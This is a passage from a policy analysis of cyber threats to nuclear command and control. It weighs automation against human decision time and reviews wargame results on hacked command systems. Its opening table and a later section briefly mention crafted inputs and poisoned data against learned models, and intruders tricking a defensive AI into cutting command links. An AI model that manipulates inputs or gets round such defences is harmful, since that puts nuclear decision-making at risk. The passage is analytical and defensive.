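| Crafted inputs and poisoned data | Only if the software learns from data | Only if the software learns from data | Only through what the commander is shown | Only if a learned model judges the conditions |
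| Common-mode failure | Yes, if one program merges the sensors | Yes, if leaders see nothing else | Partly, if commanders share the same data | Yes, if one program or circuit checks every condition |
| Automation bias | Yes | Yes, most of all | Partly | Only where a person can still stop the launch |
| Faked launch conditions | No | No | Yes, but the commander can investigate | Yes |

A simple device like Perimeter would be almost immune to crafted inputs and poisoned data but very vulnerable to faked conditions. Lowther and McGiffin's system would be vulnerable to nearly everything in the table. Neuman's routing software would face mainly the first objection.

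### Isolation, defensive AI and human error

Engineers can keep the most important equipment simple and disconnected. A circuit with a handful of parts needs no updates, and engineers can test every state it can be in. Unal and Lewis also note that nuclear command systems use both digital and analogue routes, so an attack on one may not stop the other.

Unal and Lewis are less confident about isolation. Stuxnet reached Iran's disconnected centrifuges on a thumb drive, and in 2016 Israeli researchers extracted data from an isolated computer through the sound of its cooling fan. Stuxnet is the more worrying example because it shows how hostile software can get into an isolated system, while the fan method required that software to be there already. Unal and Lewis conclude that states should stop relying on isolation and protect their systems in layers.

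Simple hardware is a good way to protect a launch circuit or a radio link. It does not help protect the tools that STRATCOM wants, because a program that draws up war plans in minutes from terabytes of data must be complex and connected to its sources.

AI can also protect these systems. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is incorporating AI into NC3 cybersecurity, although it gives nuclear uses of AI in general a low priority. An example from 1997 suggests why better monitoring is worth having. The National Security Agency tested American military networks and showed that hackers could get into the telecommunications system through commercial software. In response, the military bought intrusion detectors, which revealed a real attack within months.

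*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that AI could improve cybersecurity but could also pose new threats to command and control in an adversary's hands. The risk from automating defense depends largely on how much power the defensive program has. If it only watches the network and alerts an engineer, an intruder who corrupts it can hide or cause a false alarm, but cannot alter an order. If it can disconnect suspicious links by itself, an intruder might trick it into cutting the president off from his forces, which is one of the attacks it was meant to prevent.

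The hardest objection for critics of automation to answer is that people can be deceived too. An officer can believe a forged message, give in to blackmail, or panic, and much of NTI's own study is about such attacks. In 1980, the duty controller at the bomber headquarters sent crews to start their engines even though NORAD had no sign of any launch. Replacing a person with a machine may therefore remove one weakness while adding another.

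Critics can answer that a flaw in a program is present in every copy, while people seldom all make the same mistake. Torges recommends that militaries follow nuclear command in limiting how much force any one compromised point can control and requiring more than one party to commit that force. But this protection depends on people having different information. Ten officers who read the same merged display provide little more protection than one, because a false picture that convinces the first will probably convince the others.

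## The case for longer decision time and independent human checks

Supporters of a third position in the dispute over automation argue that leaders need time to check a warning that may be false, and that a faster response only makes a mistake harder to stop. They reject the assumption, which the other two sides mostly share, that someone or something must act within minutes of a warning.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer start from the premise that technical security alone cannot give leaders enough confidence in their nuclear systems. They advise the American government to assume that the digital parts may already be compromised. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher and member of their study group, concludes in a comment printed with their findings that these systems will probably stay vulnerable whatever engineers do. He therefore wants to change nuclear posture, meaning the forces a country keeps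 and how quickly it can fire them.

The premise is hard to dispute, since nobody can prove that a network contains no hidden intruder, but Lin's conclusion does not follow directly from it. Leaders who doubt a warning have reason to wait, but they also have reason to hurry if they doubt their communication links to the forces, because an order that would get through now might not get through in an hour. Waiting is safe only if the links are likely to survive, which is why Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend sturdier communications along with more decision time.

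### Time to check a warning

When Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote in 2018, nearly 1,000 nuclear weapons were ready to launch within minutes. They want the military to give political leaders ways to lengthen decision time without losing the ability to retaliate, possibly including a lower state of alert. If crews needed hours to prepare a missile, no president could launch it in response to a warning only minutes old. But in a crisis, both sides might rush to make their missiles ready again, and each would see the other doing it.

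A president could also keep the missiles ready but refuse to fire them on a warning alone. In the half hour before missiles from Russia were due, officers could finish the usual checks against the radars and the raw sensor data, and engineers could look for signs of tampering. Lin (2021) argues in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* that short timelines increase cyber risk because they leave operators no chance to find out whether someone has corrupted their information. He writes that extra time reduces that risk but cannot eliminate it. Waiting the full half hour would nearly eliminate the risk from a faked missile attack, however, because no warheads would arrive.

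But if the attack is real, the silo missiles may be destroyed by then. In his talk *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), Lin concedes that giving up launch under attack, which he calls launch on warning, would make the American deterrent somewhat less credible. American University's *Book Review*, on Lin's book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, explains the objection that an adversary may be more tempted to strike first if it expects retaliation to come late or not at all. Lin replies that a cyber defect producing a false warning is more likely than a deliberate nuclear war.

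That comparison is incomplete, because most false warnings do not lead to a launch. The safer policy depends on how much waiting would change the risk of a mistaken launch and the risk of a deliberate attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that under the present policy the yearly risk of a launch caused by a false warning is 10 in 100,000 and the yearly risk of a deliberate attack is 1 in 100,000, for a combined risk of 11 in 100,000. If waiting removed the danger from false warnings, it would be the safer policy unless it made a deliberate attack more than eleven times as likely. But if the yearly risk of a launch caused by a false warning were only 1 in a million, waiting would be more dangerous if it made a deliberate attack more than 10 per cent likelier.

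Nobody knows the real figures. Critics cited in the review point out that 32 American nuclear weapons accidents have caused no accidental detonation and no war, but this is weak evidence about false warnings because those accidents involved the weapons themselves. An attacker's potential gain is a better guide. An attacker that destroyed every American silo would still face the submarines at sea, so it is hard to believe that a policy of waiting would make an attack many times more likely. Lin's conclusion therefore seems right for the United States, provided that orders can still reach the submarines. Waiting would be riskier for a country with few hidden weapons.

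Lin also raises the possibility of removing the silo missiles altogether, which would take away the main reason for a hurried launch.

NTI's study group debated a compromise called "decide under attack". When warned of an incoming attack, the president would order a response. Forces would carry it out only after a set period, such as ten hours, and perhaps only once someone had confirmed the attack and identified the attacker. The president could cancel the order if the warning proved false. Supporters thought this would strengthen deterrence, because retaliation would follow even if the president died during the wait.

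Others in the group were deeply worried that a president might give a delayed order too lightly, that news of it might leak and provoke an attack, and that cancelling it might be technically difficult. If the president died, the forces would carry out the order, and nobody could adjust it to the actual attack.

If the threat is a hacker, the most serious of these problems is that the order is hard to cancel. A hacker who faked the warning could then cut the communications the president needs to cancel the response, turning a false alarm into a war. Requiring confirmed nuclear explosions before any launch would remove most of that danger. It would also make the arrangement resemble Perimeter, except that a living president would have given the order.

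### Channels that fail in different ways

Extra time helps only if officers have an independent source of data to check. If every screen shows data from the same corrupted computer, they can study a false attack for half an hour and become more convinced that it is real. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer therefore recommend using different kinds of equipment from different suppliers, reducing complexity, and keeping some non-digital systems.

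Some of that variety already exists, though mostly by accident. Senior American commanders have called the cyber threat to today's NC3 "fairly minimal". Lin thinks this is because even the newer components plug into an old network of fixed point-to-point wires with few outside connections. The military is replacing that network with one that works more like the internet. Lin expects the new network to be more vulnerable because it will have more outside connections and will do more, which takes more code.

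He proposes that designers first decide which functions are essential to nuclear command. Bomber crews must receive their orders, for example, but they may not need to send back reconnaissance reports or accept new targets in flight. Engineers would build a simple system for the essential functions and add others later. They could also build the essential ones into an entirely separate backup, for use if an intruder compromised the main network.

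Lin also wants the old and new systems to run side by side for years, with operators checking the results of one against the other. Engineers have spent decades finding and fixing faults in the old system, and no new system can have such a record. He admits that keeping both would take more people and money. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, said that the existing system worked well but that its functioning would be questionable in about a decade. The old system may therefore be a trustworthy check on its replacement for only a few more years.

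Lin accepts that software will plan more of the operations, but he wants staff to stay able to do a minimum of them by hand as a backup. His example is planning where bombers will refuel in the air. An officer who can work out a rough plan will notice when the computer's plan makes no sense, and can take over if someone has corrupted the program. Engineers have to include manual controls when they design the system. The staff also need regular practice, which a busy command may be tempted to drop once the software works well.

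Software can help people check warnings as well as process them faster. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that AI could look for odd sensor readings that indicate a faulty instrument, and compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Agahi wants people to make the final judgement, since a program may lack information about the political situation. Such a tool, like network security software, is safest when it can only recommend a second look.

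### Pledges between the United States and Russia

A government can take all of those steps alone, but others depend on its rivals. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) presents six proposals from a dialogue between American and Russian specialists outside government. The dialogue began in Moscow in 2019 and continued online in 2020 and 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The specialists did not necessarily agree with every proposal. When NTI published the proposals, it described the moment as "far from a propitious time" for new ideas of this kind.

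The most ambitious proposal is a pledge that neither country will interfere with the other's nuclear weapons, command networks or warning systems. It would cover spying as well as sabotage, because a victim could mistake one for the other. The two countries would first define which of their systems serve nuclear forces, conventional forces or both. They would also promise not to help anyone else break in and not to interfere with the nuclear systems of any country that complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Either country could start by making a public promise on its own.

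One objection to such a pledge is that neither side could check whether the other was keeping it. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot search a rival's secret hacking units for operations that may not exist. NTI acknowledges that reliable verification may be impossible and calls for research into ways to monitor a pledge. Lindsay adds a reason to expect cheating: governments want to get into an adversary's nuclear command system to gather intelligence in peacetime and to disable its weapons in war.

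NTI answers that a country would lose little by giving up this kind of spying, because what it learned would probably not be decisive, but this is doubtful. In one of Lin's scenarios, Russia or China breaks into American nuclear command during a crisis to check that the United States is not preparing a nuclear strike. Few facts would matter more to a frightened government, and a reassuring answer might even prevent a war. The temptation to break the pledge would therefore be greatest during a crisis, when a discovered intrusion would also be most dangerous.

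Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer make a different argument for a pledge that nobody can verify. If states have promised to stay out, a government that finds an intruder can more easily suppose it is a criminal or terrorist group, and need not retaliate against a rival. But this works only while governments believe that their rivals mostly keep the promise. A government that suspected a rival anyway might be angrier than if no promise had been made.

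The proposal on who approves cyber operations is more practical because a country could adopt it for its own benefit, without trusting other countries. The leaders who can order the use of nuclear weapons would have to approve any operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent. In the United States, that means the president. The rule would not stop a president who wanted to take the risk, but it would reduce the chance that a military hacking unit took it without the president's knowledge.

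The dialogue also produced a proposal that both countries stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks. NTI allows for a possible exception when an attack severely damages nuclear command or warning systems. With that exception, the proposal would rule out a nuclear response to a cyberattack on a power grid or a bank but would change little for attacks on command and warning systems.

### Separate networks

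The specialists also want both countries to consider separating their nuclear and conventional networks, so that an attack meant to win a conventional battle does not look like preparation for a nuclear one. NTI also suggests making nuclear forces less dependent on satellite navigation and other civilian infrastructure, so that an attack on that infrastructure would be less likely to affect nuclear command.

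Complete separation would be expensive, as NTI admits. The satellites that watch for intercontinental missiles also detect the shorter-range missiles used in conventional wars. A government that reserved these satellites for nuclear warning would have to buy others or fight conventional wars with less information. Engineers would also have to keep looking for unintended connections between the systems.

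Another objection is strategic, because a separate network shows an attacker which equipment is nuclear. Schneider expects the temptation to strike first to be greatest when a few large hubs serve only nuclear forces. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer note that some countries may mix nuclear and non-nuclear systems on purpose, hoping that fear of a nuclear response will protect both. They suggest that countries with separate networks could warn that any attack on the nuclear one would have serious consequences.

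The strength of this objection depends on the attacker. A country that wants to avoid nuclear war needs to know which network to leave alone, while a country planning a disarming strike would use the same knowledge to choose its targets. A misread intrusion in a conventional war seems more likely than a successful disarming strike, so separation probably does more good than harm. This is especially true if the nuclear network also has many small parts instead of a few hubs.

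The United States instead plans to move towards joining NC3 to the Pentagon's network for all the services. Lin says this is partly because the services control the money for most of the equipment, and most of their work is not nuclear. He would let STRATCOM spend some of that money itself. A cheaper suggestion in his talk is that war planners write down, for each planned conventional attack, how an adversary might mistake it for an attack on its nuclear forces. This might keep the United States from alarming another country, though it would not protect American systems.

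### Lines between rivals

A government that suspects an intrusion can ask its rival about it. Under the 2023 proposals, the United States and Russia would use their existing "cyber hotline" within hours of a suspicious incident that affects nuclear systems. They would agree in advance on what to tell each other, including how much technical detail to give. They would also notify each other of cyber exercises, much as a 1972 agreement between their navies lets them explain what their ships are doing at sea.

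A response within hours is fast enough for suspected malware but far too slow for a missile warning. NTI also cautions that the existing links between the two countries' risk-reduction centres might not survive a nuclear crisis, and recommends new secure lines between the leaders. These lines would be useful in the scenarios NTI's study group considered only if they avoided commercial networks, which an attacker might bring down at the same time.

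Even a perfect hotline would be of limited use, because if Moscow called to ask about missiles on its screens, Washington would deny having launched them whether or not it had. Evidence would make the denial more credible. In June 2000 the two countries' presidents agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share data from their warning systems around the clock. It never opened. The governments argued over taxes and legal liability, Russia grew more worried about American missile defences, and another attempt in 2009 also failed.

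NTI suggests reviving the idea as a virtual centre, which could include China. It also proposes a simpler shared list of announced missile and space launches, so that an officer who saw an unexpected plume could check whether a country had announced the launch. The list would clear up honest misunderstandings about one or two rockets, but it would help much less against a faked mass attack, which no country would have announced. Officers would also have to treat the shared data with suspicion, since an intruder could corrupt it like any other source.

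### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways that error, intrusion or false warning could lead to unintended use. In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, Andreasen (2024) considers worldwide adoption of such safeguards the best way to reduce the danger of a nuclear blunder. Reviews have a practical advantage over pledges because, as NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* points out, a state can carry one out without negotiating with anyone.

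The model is an American review by an independent committee, which delivered its final report in 1992. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up the committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee heard from outside experts, had teams argue against its findings, and took account of dissenting views. It examined whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and carry out a genuine order in time.

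The fail-safe review also considered a coded electronic lock for nuclear weapons at sea and a device to destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. The Navy had fitted the locks to its missile submarines by 1996 or 1997, which is the clearest public evidence that such a review can lead to change. Very little is public about what happened to the second idea, but the Pentagon presumably did not adopt it, since American missiles still cannot be stopped in flight. Such a device would have its own cyber risk, because an enemy who obtained the codes could destroy the retaliatory force in the air.

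The committee's other ideas included a common vocabulary with Russia for nuclear command and joint arrangements to warn of launches. Neither seems to have made much progress, judging by Hayes's complaints about STRATCOM's private terminology and the fate of the Moscow centre. Much of the 1992 report is still classified.

Congress ordered a new review in the defence act for fiscal 2022. According to *The Fail-Safe Review*, NTI's fact sheet on the plan, the review would cover the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that detect and assess an attack. It was meant to find safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use after a false warning. The review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. Little else about the result is public, so nobody outside government can judge whether it led to any changes.

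That secrecy makes reviews less useful for reassuring rivals, because a state can make itself safer in private without its rivals knowing. NTI and its partners have tried to spread the practice through workshops with officials and experts from Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan. The 2023 proposals call on Russia to conduct a review as well.

In September 2026 Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI, called for a new generation of reviews that would cover AI. Like Shaw and colleagues, she says in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems would behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement was central, and that engineers could test equipment adequately before relying on it. Williams thinks all three assumptions may no longer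 hold.

She also observes that the people who build advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officers do not understand the models. A useful review would need both groups, and the builders would need clearance to see how the military uses their products. The review would have to cover both the command system and the software that intelligence analysts and planners use.

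Keeping reviews up to date may be the harder problem. Thirty years passed between the first American review and the law that ordered the second. The locks that resulted from the first review are simple devices that change slowly, but a developer can replace an AI model within months. Reviewers who approved a briefing tool would have to repeat at least part of their work whenever its software changed.

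## What decision-makers do when told their command system can be hacked

Each side in the dispute over automation makes assumptions about how leaders would react to learning that a hacker might cut them off from their weapons. Leaders might strike early, while the weapons still work. Ashton Carter, later the American defense secretary, warned in 1987 that alarm about a vulnerable command system could lead a superpower to seriously consider striking first. Leaders might also hold back, because a country unsure of its weapons has reason to avoid a nuclear confrontation. Or they might hand control to lower commanders or to machines, so that retaliation no longer depends on links a hacker could cut. If they chose machines, cyber threats would lead to automation even if automation was unwise.

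No public record shows a leader facing this choice, so the best evidence comes from a wargame. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran sessions with 580 players in 115 teams between May 2018 and May 2020, and reported the results in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023).

### The game and its four conditions

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented country, Our State, and shared out posts such as head of state and defence minister. Our State's neighbour, Other State, had equal military and nuclear strength. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in part of Our State, sends in security forces, declares the region its own, and says it will use any means to protect it, "including the nuclear option". In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

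All the teams played the first scenario and 97 played the second. They had no live opponent. Each team wrote a plan and chose from a list of sixteen actions, and the players then filled in individual surveys. The two scenarios together took about three hours.

Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned the teams to four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon against Other State's NC3, some had a vulnerability in their own, some had both, and some had neither. Teams with the vulnerability received a handout with intelligence that Other State had found a way into Our State's NC3 and thought an attack would probably succeed. The attack would stop Our State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time and would be fairly hard to trace at first, and it was "unclear how to mitigate" the vulnerability. The handout on the cyber weapon described an attack on Other State's NC3 in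 nearly the same words.

### Which teams used nuclear weapons

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Most relied on diplomacy and sanctions while they mobilised forces and strengthened their defences. In the second scenario, 85 per cent of teams ordered air attacks and 81 per cent put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 9 per cent used nuclear weapons.

| What the team had | Teams in each scenario | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Hacked enemy NC3, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
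|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 27, then 24 | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weapon and vulnerability | 30, then 26 | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 30, then 23 | 28% | Just over 30%, counted together with the teams that had neither | None |
| Neither | 28, then 24 | 28% | As above | None |

The percentages imply that eight teams used nuclear weapons, five with only the cyber weapon and three with both, although the overall figure of 9 per cent implies nine. If the cyber weapon had made no difference, the chance that all eight teams would have one would be about 4 in 1,000, so the link between having it and using nuclear weapons is probably real, at least among these players. The difference between five teams and three could easily be luck.

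The written plans suggest why the weapon made teams bolder. Many players thought hacking was less likely to escalate the crisis than other attacks, partly because it was covert. In the second scenario, 43 plans called for destroying or disabling Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on hacking alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four did not use it. One team that had only the weapon planned to attack Other State's nuclear command, give it three hours to withdraw, and threaten a nuclear attack if it refused.

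Schneider and colleagues attribute much of this to overconfidence, which is only partly fair. The handout said that the weapon had a high probability of success, so it was reasonable for players to believe it. Better evidence of overconfidence is that about 30 per cent of the teams without a weapon planned to hack Other State's nuclear command, although their handout said they had no access. But they may have got the idea from the form, reproduced in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, which listed an attack on nuclear command among its sixteen actions. Players also trusted their weapon more than they feared their vulnerability. The wording may explain some of that, since the handouts stated the weapon's chance of success as a fact but gave the danger to Our State only as Other State's assessment.

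None of the 23 teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, and no team cited fear of being hacked in its plan as its reason for using them. This is good evidence against the idea that vulnerability usually drives leaders to strike first. It does not rule out a smaller but still dangerous effect. Even if such teams had a 12 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons, all 23 would refrain about one time in twenty.

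The evidence that vulnerability makes leaders hold back is weaker, since the teams with neither a weapon nor a vulnerability used no nuclear weapons either. It comes mainly from the surveys. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent said after the first scenario that the vulnerability had restrained their nuclear use, and 48 per cent said so after the second. But one explained that "we didn't think we'd be able to", and another doubted that the country's nuclear deterrent was real. These players held back because they thought the weapons might not fire. A leader who expected most of the missiles to keep working for another hour would not have that reason to wait.

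In the second scenario, 92 per cent of teams that had the weapon and were themselves vulnerable attacked Other State's nuclear command. One wrote that it had to assume its own system was compromised, so it would attack the enemy's to buy time. In the calmer first scenario, 45 per cent of teams with the weapon alone used it, and teams that were also vulnerable used it only about half as often. Fear of being hacked in return seems to have deterred teams only while the stakes were low. That is a bad sign for the pledge proposed by American and Russian specialists, under which the two countries would stay out of each other's nuclear systems.

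### Did vulnerability lead to automation?

Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" responded to the vulnerability by predelegating nuclear use or even automating it. This is their most relevant finding for the dispute over automation, but the published evidence for it is qualitative. They do not say how many teams did this, and they quote four plans, three from teams with only a vulnerability and one from a team with both.

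The team with both gave lower commanders authority to retaliate against a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State it had done so. Another team would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". A third planned to disable its command system to protect it and bring it to "an autonomous level". The fourth would hack Other State's nuclear command and announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

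Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were willing to take the human out of the loop, but none of the quoted plans plainly describes a machine ordering a launch. "Dead hand orders" could be standing orders to crews, like the sealed letters aboard British submarines. An "autonomous level" could mean that units cut off from the network would act on their own. The fourth team put the word "announce" in quotation marks, so it may have been planning a bluff. The plans are better evidence that vulnerable teams loosened central control than that they trusted a computer with the decision.

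Four of the 60 vulnerable teams is about 7 per cent, but this is a minimum, because the form had no box for predelegation or automatic launch and teams had to think of either themselves. *Group 1 Questions (NC3 Access/Vulnerabilities)*, a player survey from the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research institute where Schneider works, also leaves such answers to a space marked "Other". The larger problem is that nobody has reported how many teams without a vulnerability made similar plans, so the game cannot show that the vulnerability caused them.

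Cold War history is probably better evidence, because governments with real weapons did what these teams did. Eisenhower's predelegation and the Soviet Perimeter system came from a fear of nuclear strikes rather than hackers, but commanders faced much the same problem.

Loosening control makes a mistaken launch more likely, as Lindsay points out for weapons set to fire automatically. The team that told its commanders to retaliate for a cyberattack alone made perhaps the most dangerous choice of the four, because commanders who mistook a breakdown for hacking could start a nuclear war when no one had attacked. One player wrote in the survey that the vulnerability had encouraged autonomy but also a return to analogue equipment. The return to analogue equipment is closer to what advocates of independent checks recommend.

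### How far the game resembles a real crisis

The vulnerability was a worst case. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that such an effective attack is unlikely unless a country has a highly centralised command system with very few backups. They chose it because they reasoned that if even this threat did not change players' behaviour, a weaker one would not either. That reasoning is sensible for most effects, but it may fail for first strikes. Some players held back because they doubted that their weapons would fire, and a weaker threat would leave more weapons usable and more reason to use them quickly. The worst case also probably exaggerates how bold a cyber weapon would make a real government, which would have to rely on code that had never run against its target.

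The handout described a threat to the ability to launch but did not suggest that a warning might be false, so no player had to decide whether missiles on a screen were real. In her 2026 network analysis, Schneider cites the game, along with past false alarms, as evidence that people are very cautious about nuclear false alarms. The past cases support her claim, but the game included no false alarms. It also did not test data tampering, which she considers the most dangerous kind of cyberattack.

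Players had far more time than a president would have during a missile attack. The game is therefore some evidence of whether leaders would use nuclear weapons first in a worsening crisis, but little evidence of whether they would launch under attack.

The players were mostly senior professionals, not heads of state, and their decisions put no real city at risk. One former head of state did use the online version, and 16 per cent of players described themselves as nuclear experts. Others included students, naval officers and people from Silicon Valley. The players seem to have paid attention, since 97.5 per cent of those in an online session answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who read the same material in a survey.

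Group decision-making may also have hidden the danger of a single reckless leader. One player reported that the team had "overruled and impeached" its head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons. An American president needs nobody's agreement to use them, so the cabinet format probably makes nuclear use look less likely than it would be under a reckless leader who could act alone.

Nobody played Other State, so no one responded when a team hacked its command system or put nuclear forces on alert. A real government that saw its links failing might have backed down or launched its missiles. The 21 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of the risk of war. The game also cannot show whether announcing predelegation would have deterred a hacker, as advocates of automatic retaliation would expect.

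### When the victim does not know

The vulnerable teams knew about their weakness. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that a weakness the victim has not discovered is more dangerous, because the two sides then have different ideas of who is stronger.

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a country can show its missiles to a rival without making them much less useful, since the rival still cannot stop them all. The Soviet Union, for example, paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. But a cyber weapon usually works only while it is secret, so a country that has broken into its rival's nuclear command cannot use that success to persuade the rival to back down. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the "cyber commitment problem".

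Suppose, with invented figures, that a government will press on in a crisis if it puts the chance of nuclear retaliation below 20 per cent. After secretly hacking its rival's command system, it puts the chance at 10 per cent and refuses to back down. The rival, unaware of the hack, thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of being able to retaliate, so it expects the other side to give way and stands firm too. If the rival knew that its real chance was 10 per cent, it might make concessions. But if the attacker offers proof, the rival will repair the flaw, and the chance will return to 95 per cent.

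What happens in such a crisis depends on what the victim notices and whether it can fix the problem:

| What the victim believes | If nobody has broken in | If someone has broken in |
|---|---|---|
| Its system is sound | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| It has an intruder that it cannot remove | The rival can bluff, or the victim may rush to use its weapons | The rival can force concessions, or the victim may rush to use its weapons |
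| It has removed an intruder | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

The vulnerable teams in the 2023 game belong in the middle row, since they knew about the problem but had no clear way to fix it. Gartzke and Lindsay predicted that such a victim would either make concessions or rush to use its weapons. The teams did not rush, and few gave up the disputed territory. Teams with only the cyber weapon acted much as their argument suggests an attacker would when it feels safe. The game could not test the most dangerous case, in which a confident attacker faces an unsuspecting victim, because the teams never played against each other.

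Gartzke and Lindsay have some evidence that governments would want such a weapon. During the Cold War, an East German spy obtained documents about an alleged American programme called CANOPY WING. It included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send Soviet submarines false commands in computer-simulated voices. The details are sketchy, and the documents do not show that any of it would have worked.

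One objection is that few nuclear powers can still be wholly unsuspecting. A government that has read years of warnings about hacked command systems may doubt its own deterrent even if it finds no intruder, and so act more cautiously. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen but expect governments to keep underestimating their weakness. The attacker can also be wrong. If the victim has quietly removed the malware, the attacker will go into the crisis believing it still has an advantage.

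They consider the danger greatest when a strong country faces a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the stronger country is more likely to get into the other's command system and the weaker one is less likely to notice. Even so, they say such hacking adds to a risk that is still minuscule.

### Newer games and the missing experiment

The Hoover Institution has finished collecting data from the original game, which more than 600 people have played. Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* describes a newer series that addresses some of the original's gaps. One set of experiments varies the structure of the early-warning network, and the other varies cyber vulnerabilities in the platforms that carry nuclear weapons. No results appear to be public.

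The Hoover Institution's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game*, a set of briefing slides from February 2023, shows two other improvements. The organisers play the adversary, and a team's first move affects its second. Teams also choose their nuclear orders separately from the rest of their plan. However, a sample plan in the slides puts nuclear forces on alert and predelegates launch authority to platform commanders. If many teams do the same, it will be hard to tell whether they were responding to the threat or copying the example.

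*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a different experiment. In crisis games in early 2023, researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI across its national security system. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the strategy of the players, who had at least ten years of national security experience. This gives reason to doubt that AI in general changes how a rival behaves, but the games did not test a hacked command system or an announced automatic launch.

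The easiest next step would be to count how many of the written plans from the 2023 game included predelegation or automatic launch in each condition. The people counting should not know which condition each plan came from.

A new experiment would have to separate threats that the earlier game left out or combined. Some teams would learn that a hacker might stop their launch orders, others that a hacker might have faked their warnings, and a control group would face neither threat. The damage should range from a few minutes' interruption to a lasting shutdown. In some sessions a live opponent would respond and the players would have only minutes to decide, and in some a single leader would decide. The players should include people who have held real nuclear responsibilities.

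The form should offer predelegation and automatic launch as separate choices, alongside backup links, manual control and waiting. Some teams should get a blank form instead, to test whether the list suggests options they would not have thought of. If threatened teams chose automatic launch more often than the others, even with backup links available, that would be strong evidence that cyber threats make leaders more likely to choose automation. If they chose the backup links, the plans of 2023 might mainly reflect a lack of better options.

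Such a study would have to be much larger than the 2023 game, which had between 23 and 30 players. To reliably detect a rise in the share of teams choosing automatic launch from, say, 10 to 25 per cent, researchers would need about 100 teams in each condition, or some 500 players.

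## Whether automation saves useful minutes and makes false warnings rarer

Supporters of faster software say it would give the president more minutes to decide and produce fewer false warnings. Nobody has published a test of either claim on a working nuclear warning system. But rough timings for a missile attack are public, and simple probability shows what software would have to do to make a warning more trustworthy.

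### Where the minutes go

To launch under attack, a president must decide within the flight time of the attacking missile, minus the time needed for detection, assessment, briefing and the launch itself. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), satellites would detect an attack within three minutes of launch, warning crews would have three or four minutes to judge whether it was genuine, and the president's briefing would last no more than one minute. A declassified 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from the president's decision until Minuteman missiles reached high altitude at about seven minutes.

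The table adds up the longest of these figures for each step.

| Step | Missile from Russia (30 minutes) | Missile from a nearby submarine (15 minutes) | Could software shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 3 | 3 | Hardly |
| Crews assess the warning | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Wait for the radars | 3 | 0 | No |
| Briefing | 1 | 1 | Slightly |
| Order goes out and missiles get clear | 7 | 7 | Only the sending of the order |
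| Left for the president | 12 | 0 | |

The first column includes a wait because the radars don't pick up a missile from Russia until about ten minutes after launch. The second column assumes that a coastal radar would detect the submarine's missile while the crews were still assessing the satellite data.

The twelve minutes match the Union of Concerned Scientists' maximum, but other estimates are lower. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three minutes at best in an attack from Russia. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, writes that in some high-threat situations the briefing might take 30 seconds and the president might have six minutes or less. The estimates differ partly because they include different steps in a launch. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, allow two minutes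 for the ICBM launch process, while Blair writes that up to 400 missiles would leave their silos within five minutes of the order.

The submarine case could be worse than the table suggests. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) puts the flight time at as little as 10 to 15 minutes, and the steps in the table would take five minutes too long if the flight lasted ten. Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* that a submarine missile on a low trajectory could arrive in about the time it takes to launch an ICBM. No improvement in software would give the president time for a considered decision to launch the silo-based missiles before such an attack hit them.

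### What software could shorten

Physics fixes much of the timetable. A rocket has to climb before anyone can work out where it is going, a radar cannot detect a missile below its horizon, and software cannot make the American missiles climb faster. Software could speed up the crews' assessment and the sending of the order, which Blair says takes a couple of minutes.

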